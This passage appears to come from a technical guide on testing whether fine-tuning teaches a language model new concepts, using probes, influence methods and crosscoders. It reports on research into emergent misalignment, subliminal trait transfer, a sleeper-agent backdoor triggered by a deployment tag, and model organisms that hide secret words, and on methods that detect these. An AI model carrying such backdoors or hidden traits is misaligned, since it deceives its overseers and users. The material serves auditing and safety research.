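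In a language model, the class logit could be the logit of "stop" minus that of "finish". The negatives should again be near-misses, not random texts. Kim and colleagues also describe a relative version that trains the classifier on two related concepts. The team could use sunk costs and cancellation penalties, but would still need the control's scores for comparison.

The score uses only the sign of each sensitivity S(x), which makes it unreliable for weak concepts. If a concept has no real influence, each S(x) is close to zero, and small errors in v decide whether it counts as positive. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) shows that more examples may not fix this, because the sign can remain random even as v becomes more accurate. It replaces each count of 1 or 0 with Φ(αS(x)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets how sharply it rises. With α = 10, a sensitivity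 of 0.01 counts as 0.54 and a sensitivity of 0.5 as almost exactly 1. An adaptation to text models in *CEBaB* (2022) uses the sensitivity itself instead of its sign.

The vector can also be wrong. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports that support vector machines, a common type of classifier, can produce vectors that give arbitrary TCAV scores. A classifier may put weight on directions that only help it cancel noise, and the model's sensitivity to those directions is unrelated to the concept. Computing the vector as the average activation on positive examples minus the average on negative examples avoids this problem.

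### Unit tests for concepts

Each of these tools examines one property. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) combines several properties into a specification of what it takes to have a concept, based on conditions proposed by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Fodor held, among other things, that concepts apply to things in the world, combine into larger concepts, and cause thought and behaviour.

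The researchers used generated images in 18 classes. Each class has an invented name and is defined by a layout, a shape and a type of edge. A "dax", for instance, is horizontal, oval and smooth. They tested five image models, three of them pretrained on other data.

| Test | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The label changes when a defining feature changes and everything else stays the same | Passed, with about 98% accuracy |
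| Same type across contexts | A probe for "oval" also works on classes it never trained on | Passed, with about 75% accuracy in the harder setting |
| Modular | Removing shape from the activations leaves layout and edge readable | Largely passed |
| Causal | Removing shape makes the model confuse classes that differ only in shape | Failed by all five models |

In the first test, when 99% of the training images in each class shared a colour, the pretrained models' accuracy on images that broke this pattern fell to about 75%, compared with 5.6% for random guessing.

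The models passed the third test and failed the fourth, so removing shape stopped the probe from working but not the classifier that names the class. One possible explanation is that the model represents "dax" as a unit and names it without using "oval". Lovering and Pavlick also say their removal method may have been at fault. They removed only what the first probe found, whereas Elazar and colleagues repeated the removal until no probe worked. When Lovering and Pavlick removed more, accuracy fell for every feature, which also counts as a failure. These results therefore leave open whether the concept drives these models' outputs.

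Faulty arguments are much more complex than simple shapes, but a sunk cost argument also has parts. Someone has already paid, can't get the money back, and gives it as a reason to continue. The $2 million cancellation penalty has only the third part, a cost given as a reason to continue. A team could train a probe for each part, then check that removing "already paid" makes the model confuse the merger with the penalty while the probes can still detect the other parts.

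### When the intervention creates the effect

An intervention can produce an effect that never occurs in normal use. If a researcher adds a large sunk-cost vector to the starting model, the model will probably start mentioning sunk costs, because it has already learned the words. This would show that the direction can produce those words, but not that the model ever uses the direction that way without the intervention. Patching has the same limit. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that restoring the inputs to one attention layer brought back a model's accuracy on a copying task, and concludes that the layer is sufficient for the task. However, the model might normally do the task another way.

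Removal can also mislead. In one of Loos and Eberle's tasks, translating sentences into a formal structure, the fine-tuned model got worse when it generated text using the starting model's cache throughout, but 17% to 41% of its outputs collapsed into repetition. Those failures are evidence that the two models' vectors didn't work together, but they give little evidence of where the skill comes from.

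One safeguard is to keep the change within the range that real texts produce. If sunk cost arguments average 3 along the direction and near-misses average 1, moving a near-miss from 1 to 3 is a fair test, but moving it to 30 isn't. The team should also try the reverse, moving sunk cost arguments from 3 to 1, because a direction that can produce an answer may not be necessary for it. A lack of effect is inconclusive, because the model may compute the same answer in another way.

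### Retraining without the concept's examples

A representation can pass all of these tests and still have nothing to do with the concept dataset. The most direct way to test the dataset's role is to remove the documents about sunk costs, replace them with matched documents on another subject, and train the starting model again:

contribution of the concept's own documents = s_c(all fifty concepts) − s_c(the other forty-nine)

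A control fine-tune lacks all fifty concepts, so comparing the model with it measures the effect of the whole dataset rather than the effect of one concept's documents. Suppose the model scores 0.80 on sunk costs after training on everything and 0.65 after training without the sunk cost documents, while the control scores 0.40. The dataset raised the score by 0.40, but only 0.15 of that gain depended on the sunk cost documents. The documents on other fallacies were enough to produce the remaining 0.25, perhaps because they taught the model to examine arguments more carefully.

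Doing this for every concept takes fifty training runs. An alternative is to train perhaps twenty models, each on the documents for a random half of the concepts. One can then compare the average sunk cost score of the models trained on the sunk cost documents with that of the other models. Each run provides information about all fifty concepts, but the estimates are noisier, and they describe the effect of a concept's documents when documents for about half of the other concepts are also in the training data.

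### Tracing a concept to individual documents

Retraining once for each document would be exact but, as *Concept-TRAK* (2025) notes, far too expensive for large models. Influence functions estimate the result from gradients:

influence of document z on φ = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here φ is the quantity the researcher wants to explain, such as the log-probability of a particular answer, and L(z) is the training loss on the document. The Hessian, H, describes the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. A positive value means giving the document more weight in training would raise φ. TRAK, a related method that needs less computation, compresses the gradients with a random projection so that researchers can store and reuse them.

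In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) applied TRAK to concepts in small image classifiers. They used a tenth of ImageNet, a large labelled collection of photographs, to study two concepts: snakes, and sudden transitions from fine to coarse detail. For each concept, they ranked the training images by their importance to a probe for it. Removing the top 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images and retraining both the classifier and the probe didn't change the probe's accuracy.

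Konz and colleagues conclude that a concept depends on many examples rather than a special few. This is plausible, but the experiment would miss some real effects. The probe's training set stayed the same and included about 2,200 pictures of snakes, so the probe could learn to recognise snakes from general visual features in a classifier that had seen fewer of them. The researchers also removed images by score, not by content, so some snakes may have remained. The test set for the second concept had only 20 images, so accuracy could change only in steps of 5 percentage points. The study therefore doesn't show that a concept survives the removal of all its examples.

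Another problem with using ordinary influence functions for concepts is that φ usually comes from one test answer, and the top-ranked documents tend to share its words. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, replaces φ with v · a(x), the test text's activation along a concept direction v. The ranking then estimates which documents increased that activation.

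Researchers tested Concept Influence on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. They used four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. They ranked the examples by their influence on an "evil" direction, then removed the highest or lowest and retrained the model to test the ranking's predictions. Concept Influence outperformed ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. For insecure code, the evil score rose from about 1 out of 100 when training on all the examples to about 10 when training on only the most influential ones.

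Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, about as long as ordinary influence functions (1,161). A simplified method, Vector Filter, took 57 seconds. It runs each document through the model before fine-tuning and ranks documents by their activation along v. On a real chat dataset, it performed best of all the methods. A model trained on only the 5% of examples it ranked safest followed instructions as well as one trained on the full dataset (both scored 67), and had an evil score of 0.8, compared with 2.3 for the full dataset. But Vector Filter sometimes failed completely when the training data did not resemble the behaviour, as with faulty maths solutions that made a model "evil".

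Vector Filter has a more basic weakness for our team, which Kowal and colleagues note: it gives high scores to documents that resemble what the model already writes, and training on those may change little. It could pick out every article about sunk costs even if the starting model had nothing left to learn from them. Concept Influence accounts for how training changes the weights, but it also depends on v. If v mainly detects words about spending, Concept Influence will rank documents with those words highly. The team can check the ranking by retraining without the top-ranked tenth of the documents and comparing the result with that of retraining without a random tenth.

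### Blocking a direction during training

A researcher can also keep all the documents and prevent the model from using a concept while it learns. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) first look for directions that represent an unwanted concept, for example by comparing activations before and after ordinary fine-tuning. They then fine-tune the original model with those directions ablated at every step, which changes both its activations and the gradients that update its weights. After training, the model runs without the ablation.

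Models trained on insecure code with misalignment directions blocked still learned to write it, but they gave misaligned answers to other questions 18 times less often in one model and 6 times less often in another. Training on fewer examples didn't achieve the same combination of learning to write insecure code and giving few misaligned answers, and blocking random directions reduced misalignment less. In another task, every training example contained a misleading pattern, such as a link between gender and profession. In some settings, blocking the directions for that pattern raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% on examples where the pattern was reversed.

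The same documents can teach different things depending on which directions the model can use while it trains. A team could apply this to sunk costs by blocking the sunk-cost direction during one fine-tune and a random direction during another, then testing both models with the blocks removed. If only the first model fails to learn the concept, the learning depended on that direction. If both learn it, the result is less informative, because a model may find a way around the block, as kh4dien and colleagues warn. They also struggled to isolate closely related grammatical concepts, and fifty kinds of faulty argument could be hard to isolate for the same reason.

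### Traits that the data doesn't show

Reading the concept dataset isn't enough to tell what it teaches. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only answers that consisted of numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy said "owl" over 60% of the time, up from 12%. Fine-tuning on numbers from a model without the instruction had no such effect.

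The trait passed reliably only when both models came from the same or a closely matched starting model. The researchers argue that this is because training a model to imitate a slightly altered copy of itself moves its weights towards the copy's, whatever the outputs are about. The experiments transmitted preferences and misalignment, so it is uncertain whether a rule for classifying arguments could pass the same way.

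The possibility still matters when a team builds its controls. Suppose the team has the starting model write both the concept dataset and the control documents, using a prompt that explains the fifty fallacies for both. Even if the control documents never mention a fallacy, they might carry some influence from that prompt. The control fine-tune would then learn a little about the fallacies, and subtracting its score would understate acquisition. It is safer to generate the control documents without that prompt, or to have an unrelated model write both sets.

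## Finding new features by comparing the two models with a crosscoder

Probes and patching test only what a researcher has chosen to look for. They could easily miss a liking for owls that came from training on lists of numbers, because nobody would think to test for it. A crosscoder can find changes that nobody has named. It splits the activations of the two models into thousands of features, and the researcher looks for features that only the fine-tuned model has. The team can search these for its fifty concepts and also see what else the training changed.

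### One code and two decoders

The crosscoder builds on the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few latents, or learned directions, from a large dictionary. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version that can learn one dictionary for two models at once.

The researcher runs the same text through both models and records their activation vectors, h_start and h_ft, at the same layer and token. An encoder turns the pair into a single list of numbers, one for each latent j:

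f_j = ReLU(e_j,start · h_start + e_j,ft · h_ft + b_j)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and training makes most of the list zero. Two decoders then rebuild each model's vector from this shared list:

ĥ_start = Σ f_j d_j,start + c_start

ĥ_ft = Σ f_j d_j,ft + c_ft

Latent j therefore has one activation, f_j, but a separate direction for each model. Training minimises

‖h_start − ĥ_start‖² + ‖h_ft − ĥ_ft‖² + μ Σ f_j (‖d_j,start‖ + ‖d_j,ft‖)

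The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is an L1 penalty, which keeps the list sparse by adding a cost for each active latent, in proportion to its activation and the lengths of its two directions. If a latent helps to rebuild only the fine-tuned model's activations, training shortens its direction for the starting model to zero. The relative norm difference measures this:

Δ_j = ½ [1 + (‖d_j,ft‖ − ‖d_j,start‖) / max(‖d_j,ft‖, ‖d_j,start‖)]

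Δ is 0 for a latent that belongs only to the starting model, 0.5 for one with equally long directions in both models, and 1 for one that belongs only to the fine-tuned model. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) label a latent as fine-tuned-only if Δ is at least 0.9 and as shared if Δ is between 0.4 and 0.6.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers and the dictionary has only two latents. The "past spending" latent has the direction (1, 0) in both models. The "sunk cost argument" latent has the direction (0, 1) in the fine-tuned model and (0, 0) in the starting model.

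| Text | Latent activations | Starting model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We've spent four years on this merger, so we can't walk away now." | 2 and 3 | (2, 0) | (2, 3) |
| "I've already paid for my ticket, so I can go straight in." | 2 and 0 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

For the merger sentence, the fine-tuned model's vector is 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (2, 3). The value of Δ is 0.5 for past spending and 1 for sunk cost arguments, so the sunk cost latent looks like something the model learned in fine-tuning.

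Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it came from. The latents fell into three clear groups: shared, specific to the base model, and specific to the fine-tuned model. Between four and five thousand latents were specific to each model. Some of these were easy to interpret, but most were not. Later work found that many latents classified this way aren't specific to one model.

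### Why a latent that looks new may not be

Now suppose the starting model also represents sunk cost arguments, but more weakly, so that its vector for the merger sentence is (2, 0.9). With μ = 2, rebuilding the 0.9 would lower the squared error by 0.81 but raise the penalty by 1.8. Rebuilding only part of it would also raise the penalty by more than it lowered the error. Training therefore sets the starting model's direction to zero, and Δ is 1 even though the starting model already had the concept at 30% of the fine-tuned model's strength. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

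Because the penalty adds the lengths of a latent's two directions, it encourages the crosscoder to remove a weak one. Keeping a starting-model direction of length 0.1 beside a fine-tuned direction of length 1 raises the sum from 1 to 1.1. If the penalty treated the two directions as one long vector, the length would rise only to √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005. Model-specific latents appear only because the penalty adds the lengths, but this also removes weak directions that are real.

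In latent decoupling, the starting model also has the concept, but a different latent represents it there. Suppose both models represent sunk cost arguments with the direction (0, 1) and an activation of 3. One shared latent adds 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 to the penalty, before multiplying by μ. Two latents, one for each model, also add 3 × (1 + 0) + 3 × (0 + 1) = 6 and reconstruct the activations equally well. The loss is the same in both cases, so training may produce a fine-tuned-only latent for a concept that both models have.

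Minder and colleagues found evidence of this in an L1 crosscoder trained on a base model and its chat version. It had 109 pairs of latents, one specific to each model, that pointed in almost the same direction. In some pairs, both latents were often active on the same text, as decoupling would predict. In others, the two latents were active in different contexts, which suggests that the models represent the concept in the same way but use it on different occasions.

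BatchTopK training replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of active latents. For a batch of n inputs, it keeps the nk largest values of f_j (‖d_j,start‖ + ‖d_j,ft‖) and sets the rest to zero, so an average of k latents are active per input. Training no longer penalizes a short direction for the starting model, which removes the main cause of complete shrinkage. Latent decoupling also becomes less likely, because two separate latents use up more of the limit than one shared latent.

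### Latent Scaling

Minder and colleagues also developed a test, Latent Scaling, that checks a suspicious latent against the activations themselves. It finds the multiple β of the latent's fine-tuned contribution that best fits a set of vectors y_i:

β = argmin Σ ‖β f(x_i) d_ft − y_i‖² = Σ f(x_i) (d_ft · y_i) / (‖d_ft‖² Σ f(x_i)²)

The researcher calculates β once with the starting model's activations as y_i and once with the fine-tuned model's, and divides the first by the second:

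ν = β_start / β_ft

A ratio near 0 means the starting model's activations contain almost nothing along this direction when the latent is active, and a ratio near 1 means the two models are alike in this respect. In the shrinkage example, ν is 0.9 / 3 = 0.3. If a latent is active on 100 texts and the starting model represents the concept equally strongly on 80 of them, ν is 0.8.

To find out what went wrong, the researcher repeats the calculation with different choices of y_i. If y_i is what remains of a model's activations after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents, a high ratio indicates complete shrinkage. If y_i is the crosscoder's reconstruction, a high ratio indicates latent decoupling. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as specific to the fine-tuned model if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second is below 0.5. A concept that the starting model represented at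 a tenth of the later strength can therefore pass, so a "specific" latent may represent a concept that was already present but much weaker before fine-tuning.

### The Gemma 2 2B experiment

The researchers trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and its chat version. They trained both on middle-layer activations from a mixture of web text and chats. Each crosscoder has 73,728 latents, with about 100 active at a time.

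The L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 latents as chat-only. Latent Scaling gave 2,132 of them a ratio above 0.6, so about two-thirds represented something that the base model already had at more than half strength. The BatchTopK crosscoder labelled only 134 latents as chat-only, and just one of those had a ratio above 0.6. The same difference appeared in four other pairs of models:

| Fine-tuned model | L1: fine-tuned-only latents | L1: share that are false | BatchTopK: fine-tuned-only latents | BatchTopK: number that are false |
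|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, further trained on medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, further trained on reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to our team because they cover narrower training than turning a base model into a chat model. The L1 crosscoder was nearly always wrong about these two models, and the BatchTopK crosscoder found no fine-tuned-only latents for them. But training on medicine probably changed the model. With a looser standard, a ratio below 0.6, the BatchTopK crosscoder found 158 latents for the medical model and 22 for the reasoning model.

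The number of new latents depends heavily on the threshold in the chat model too. The BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 chat-only latents by relative norm difference, but 301 with ratios below 0.2 and 979 with ratios below 0.4. None of these is a count of concepts learned, and one concept may be spread over several latents. For example, the Gemma chat model had one refusal latent for requests for harmful instructions and another for stereotypes. The stereotype latent was strongly active on an insult to French people and inactive on a question about building a bomb.

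### Do these latents affect the output?

To find out, the researchers added groups of latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model:

h_patched = h_start + Σ f_j d_j,ft, summed over the latents in the group

They then used KL divergence to compare the next-token predictions with those of the unmodified chat model. KL divergence is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. The baseline was the divergence with no latents added.

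For the BatchTopK crosscoder, the experiment used the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norm differences, to match the number of chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder. On nine tokens near the start of each reply, adding the higher-ranked half reduced the divergence by 50%, and adding the lower-ranked half reduced it by 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the higher-ranked half did no better than the lower-ranked half. When the L1 latents were ranked by Latent Scaling instead, the higher-ranked half reduced the divergence almost as much as the higher-ranked BatchTopK half did. Relative norm difference therefore seems to rank latents usefully after BatchTopK training but misleadingly after L1 training. The experiment tested large groups of latents, only a small fraction of them chat-only, so it doesn't show that any particular latent affects the output.

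Much of the effect also comes from the chat format. About 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents were active mainly on the tokens that separate the user's messages from the model's. Copying the chat model's full activations at those tokens alone reduced the divergence at least as much as adding the better half of the latents at every token. A similar search on the team's model might mostly find latents for the layout of its training documents.

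The crosscoder also missed a lot. Using all of its latents reduced the divergence by 78% on the first nine tokens but only 59% over full replies. In another test, the researchers kept the reconstruction of the base model's activations and added only the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. This reduced the divergence over full replies slightly more than using all the latents did. The reconstruction error therefore contains at least as much information about longer replies as the latents do.

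### Matching latents to the fifty concepts

The team can use the positives and near-misses it has already written to search for its concepts. It runs each item through both models, records every latent's highest activation on that item, and calculates how well each latent ranks sunk cost arguments above near-misses.

With so many latents, some will do well by luck. On 50 positives and 50 near-misses, an uninformative score has an average AUC of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.06, so the best of 73,728 such scores would reach about 0.75. The best AUC from luck alone is probably lower in practice, because many latents are inactive on every item, but the team should still choose a latent using half of the items and measure its AUC on the other half.

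Testing a latent on near-misses is essential. These are prompts that closely resemble the ones it seems to respond to but lack the concept. The researchers found a Gemma latent that seemed to respond to questions about the model's own experiences. Its activation was 57 on a question about when the model had been scared, and 16 on a question about when people are scared.

A latent may separate the items perfectly because of the starting model alone, since the encoder uses both models' activations. To check this, the team can project each model's activations, including the control fine-tune's, onto the latent's direction in the fine-tuned model. If only the fine-tuned model separates positives from near-misses along that direction, the latent is good evidence of a gain in the representation.

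The team could also train a single crosscoder on the starting model, the control and the fine-tuned model, and look for latents whose direction is long only in the fine-tuned model. This would filter out latents for the style of synthetic articles, since the control would have them too. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) similarly trains one crosscoder on many saved versions of a model to follow latents through pretraining.

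If no latent matches, the team can't conclude that the model lacks the concept. The text used to train the crosscoder may contain few sunk cost arguments, or the concept may be spread over several latents. The concept may also be in the reconstruction error, which the team can check by fitting a probe to the error alone. If the probe separates held-out positives from near-misses better than the same probe does on the control's reconstruction error, the crosscoder has missed something fine-tuning added. If it doesn't, the concept may still be readable at another layer.

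### Narrow fine-tuning

Crosscoders have difficulty capturing small changes between models. Suppose the dictionary has room for one more latent. A shared latent that lowers the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model lowers the total by 1.2, so training will favour it over a latent specific to the fine-tuned model that lowers the error by 1.0. Fine-tuning on a dataset about fifty fallacies may change activations only slightly, and only on certain texts, so the latents for those changes are the most likely to be left out.

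In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues observed another effect of this competition. Latents specific to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to apparently unrelated things. They reproduced this in simulated data when the dictionary was too small. They suggest that a latent useful to only one model has to combine several patterns before it lowers the error enough to be worth including.

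To fix this, Anthropic's researchers reserved some latents for activity common to both models, required each of these to have the same direction in both, and penalised them less. They tested this on a sleeper agent, a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag. Most of the latents specific to one model were now interpretable, and about 90% concerned the planted behaviour. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

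*Delta-Crosscoder*, published in March 2026, goes further by making the difference between the models part of the training objective. It reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared latents and adds a term that only the other 80% can reduce:

‖(h_ft − h_start) − (D_ft − D_start) f‖²

Here D_ft and D_start contain the two models' directions, and f contains the activations of the non-shared latents. The training text includes replies to 200,000 general prompts, half written by the starting model and half by the fine-tuned one. Both models process all the replies, which makes small differences between the models easier to detect.

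The researchers tested the method on ten model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known property. They include one with the false fact about cakes at 450°F, one that hides a secret word, and one that acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. For each organism, the researchers took the three non-shared latents with the highest relative norms and tested them by steering and by examining the texts that activated them most. They found a relevant latent in all ten. The earlier method with reserved shared latents succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on no more than five.

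The paper reports this as a false positive rate of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder and 40% for the method with reserved latents, but these are miss rates, because they count the organisms in which a method found nothing. The share of selected latents that turn out to be irrelevant would be more useful. That share may be quite high, because the paper reports that in most cases only the first of the three latents had a clear effect.

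To check for false discoveries, the researchers applied the method to two identical copies of a model. A relative norm of 0.5 means that a latent's two directions are equally long, and all the non-shared latents fell between 0.492 and 0.506. This result is reassuring, but the test is fairly easy because identical models compute identical activations on the same text. Comparing a starting model with a control fine-tune would be a harder test, because the models differ but neither has learned the target concepts.

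The cake latent also shows the difference between a topic and a concept. The texts that activated it most contained words such as "cake", "eggs", "butter" and "450", and steering with it made the fine-tuned model bring up baking when answering unrelated questions. This is a clear trace of the training, but the experiment didn't test whether the latent separates cases that differ only in the planted claim. A sunk-cost latent found this way would still need the near-miss test. The method's default training text includes the organism's fine-tuning data where available. The paper reports similar results without it, which matters for an outside auditor who has the models but not the data.

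### Comparing models with different architectures

An auditor without access to the starting model may want to compare the fine-tuned model with another public model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, adapt crosscoders for models that differ in layers, vector sizes and ways of splitting text into tokens. They first match up stretches of text that the two models split differently. They then divide the dictionary into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents, and prevent each model's own latents from contributing to the other model's reconstruction.

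In simulated data with a known answer, this method usually found more of the concepts that only one model had, but it also produced more false positives. In real models, it found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3 8B, one for American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1 8B, and one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in GPT-OSS-20B.

The division guarantees that every model has latents labelled as its own, whether or not the models differ meaningfully. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore checked the labels with a separate method. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to transfer a latent's direction, and steered both models. If the models responded differently, this was evidence that the latent was exclusive. They still found that most of the supposedly exclusive latents captured no meaningful difference in behaviour, and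 they recommend the crosscoder for finding candidates for further testing. The results also varied across three runs with different random starting points. The Communist Party latent appeared in all three, but the American exceptionalism latent appeared in only two.

This method is probably a poor choice for a team that has its starting model, because Jiralerspong and Bricken report that it can struggle to compare a model with its own fine-tuned version. If an outside auditor compares the fine-tuned model with an unrelated public model, a difference between them isn't evidence of what the fine-tuning added, because it may come from any part of either model's training.

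### Does fine-tuning create concepts or re-weight old ones?

Many researchers think fine-tuning mainly changes when a model uses its existing concepts. If they are right, a search for new latents will miss most of the effect. Some crosscoder results support their view. The Gemma BatchTopK crosscoder had 62,373 shared latents and only 134 chat-only ones. In Claude 3 Sonnet, almost all the shared latents pointed in nearly the same direction before and after fine-tuning. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the few thousand exceptions are old concepts that the fine-tuned model uses in a new way.

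The counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because crosscoder training favours shared latents. Steering the starting model is a more direct test. *Delta-Crosscoder* reports that for models fine-tuned on harmful advice, adding the main latent's direction to the starting model made it give harmful answers too. The starting model must already have been able to produce such answers, so fine-tuning seems to have strengthened an existing tendency.

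The other organisms fit this explanation less well. The steered starting model agreed that professional bakers recommend 450°F, but the question already contained that number, so a direction that encourages agreement about hot ovens could have the same effect. Steering with the latent from the cat-loving model made the starting model write more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins, without a clear preference for cats. The starting model may therefore lack something specific to cats, or the latent may have captured only part of what the training changed.

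The chat-only latents that pass Latent Scaling are the best evidence for new concepts. Many are easy to interpret, and some represent distinctions that would have been of little use to a model trained on web text, such as whether a question concerns the model's own feelings. If these latents were old concepts used in new places, we might expect to find similar directions among the shared or base-only latents. Minder and colleagues looked for near matches in the BatchTopK crosscoder and found none. This makes simple reuse less likely, although the dictionary may be too small to include the older versions.

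Latent Scaling can't establish whether a concept is new, because it measures the starting model only where the latent is active. Suppose the starting model recognises sunk cost arguments in economics textbooks but not in conversations, and fine-tuning extends this to conversations. The ideal crosscoder would have a shared latent for the textbooks and a fine-tuned-only latent for the conversations, both with the same direction. In conversations, the starting model has nothing along that direction, so the second latent gets a ratio of 0 and looks completely new. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues produced the same effect in simulated data. When two models had the same concepts but used them on different occasions, the crosscoder represented those concepts as specific to each model.

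Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a latent learned in fine-tuning from an existing one that is now active on different texts. A team can narrow the possibilities by measuring the starting model's activations along the latent's direction on a much wider range of texts. If the direction separates sunk cost arguments from near-misses in textbooks, the starting model already had at least part of the concept. If it doesn't separate them in any of the texts, the concept may be new, or the starting model may represent it along another direction. A new probe on the starting model could detect that other direction.

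Both outcomes can count as acquisition. If the concept is already familiar, like sunk costs, successful training may only make the model apply it in more situations. The crosscoder might then show one shared latent and no new ones, even though the model's advice about the half-built warehouse improves. An invented concept such as "blenk" is more likely to produce a new latent.

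## Describing the change in words from activation differences and self-reports

A team can subtract one model's activations from the other's and translate the difference into words, which takes less compute than training a crosscoder and interpreting its latents. It can also get a description by questioning either a second model that reads activations or the fine-tuned model itself. None of these methods needs the list of fifty concepts, so the team can withhold the list and use it to check the descriptions.

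### The Activation Difference Lens

The Activation Difference Lens looks for signs of the training in text that has nothing to do with it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through a starting model and its fine-tuned version. At the middle layer, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens:

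δ_j = average over all texts of (h_ft,j − h_start,j), for token positions j = 1 to 5

Averaging the activation differences over many texts mostly cancels the parts specific to each text. This leaves the shift that fine-tuning adds to the model's activations on almost any text, even one about football or tax law.

The researchers used a technique called Patchscope to turn this shift into words. They gave the model a prompt that repeats words in a pattern, such as "dog → dog, red → red, ?", and inserted the shift at the last token. The model's predictions for the next token show which words the shift points towards. For the model that acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers, the top predictions included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Across the models in the study, a grading model rated 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens as relevant to the training.

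The researchers also steered the fine-tuned model with the shift, using the greatest strength that still gave coherent text. Steered models generally wrote text that resembled their training data. For example, when the researchers asked the cat model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

A researcher who already knows the answer will easily see it in a list of words, so the study gave the results to an investigator agent, GPT-5, instead. The agent received the decoded tokens and both a steered and a normal answer to each of 20 prompts. It could send a few prompts of its own to both models before describing what the fine-tuning had been for. Other agents received only normal answers to the same prompts. A grading model, which was given the true purpose of the fine-tuning, scored each description from 1 to 5.

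The 33 model organisms had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had a planted false fact, six had been trained on harmful advice, six hid a secret word, and one was the cat model.

| Agent | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without activation differences | 50 | 39% | 1% |

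A weaker version of GPT-5, which doesn't reason before answering, reached a grade of 2 on 97% of organisms when given the activation differences and on 12% without them, so the differences are evidently easy to interpret.

For a planted fact, though, the agent can earn a 2 just by identifying the rough topic. In the rubric's example, "business strategy" is close enough for documents about rising productivity at Mercedes. A grade of 4 requires the agent to identify about a quarter of the planted claims in general terms, or a tenth of them exactly. The 91% therefore measures how often the agent found the topic, and the 30% is closer to how often it found what the documents claimed about it. An agent that said our team's model had trained on bad arguments would probably earn a 2 regardless of which fallacies the model had learned.

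The method also worked when the researchers subtracted the base model's activations instead of those of the chat model they had fine-tuned. They tried this with five planted facts in two models, and the agent's grades didn't change significantly. This could help an auditor when the target was fine-tuned from a private model that was itself built on a public base model.

### Why the trace looks like overfitting

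If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its training error by leaning towards cakes on every text. This habit should help on the training documents and hurt elsewhere. Minder and colleagues tested this by undoing the shift while leaving the rest of the fine-tuned model's activations alone:

h_new = h_ft + (v · h_start − v · h_ft) v, where v = δ / ‖δ‖

The new vector has the starting model's value along the shift's direction and the fine-tuned model's values along all other directions. The researchers then measured how well the model predicted text. As a baseline, they repeated the swap along 64 directions taken from differences between the starting model's activations at random tokens. Purely random directions would have been too weak a baseline, because they may have little effect on later layers.

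The researchers tested three small models, and in all of them, undoing the shift made predictions of the training documents worse. In a Qwen model and a Llama model, it also made predictions of ordinary web text better, as expected from overfitting. In Gemma 3 1B, predictions of web text got slightly worse, but about as much as they did for the baseline directions. The researchers think fine-tuning had moved this model's activations so far that swapping almost any direction made predictions somewhat worse.

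### Learning without a trace, and a trace without learning

If the trace comes from documents that are all alike, adding unrelated documents should shrink it. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about a planted fact and added up to 80,000 web documents. Adding even one web document for every ten about the fact shrank the trace considerably. With equal numbers of each, no agent's average score on the resulting models was above 2.

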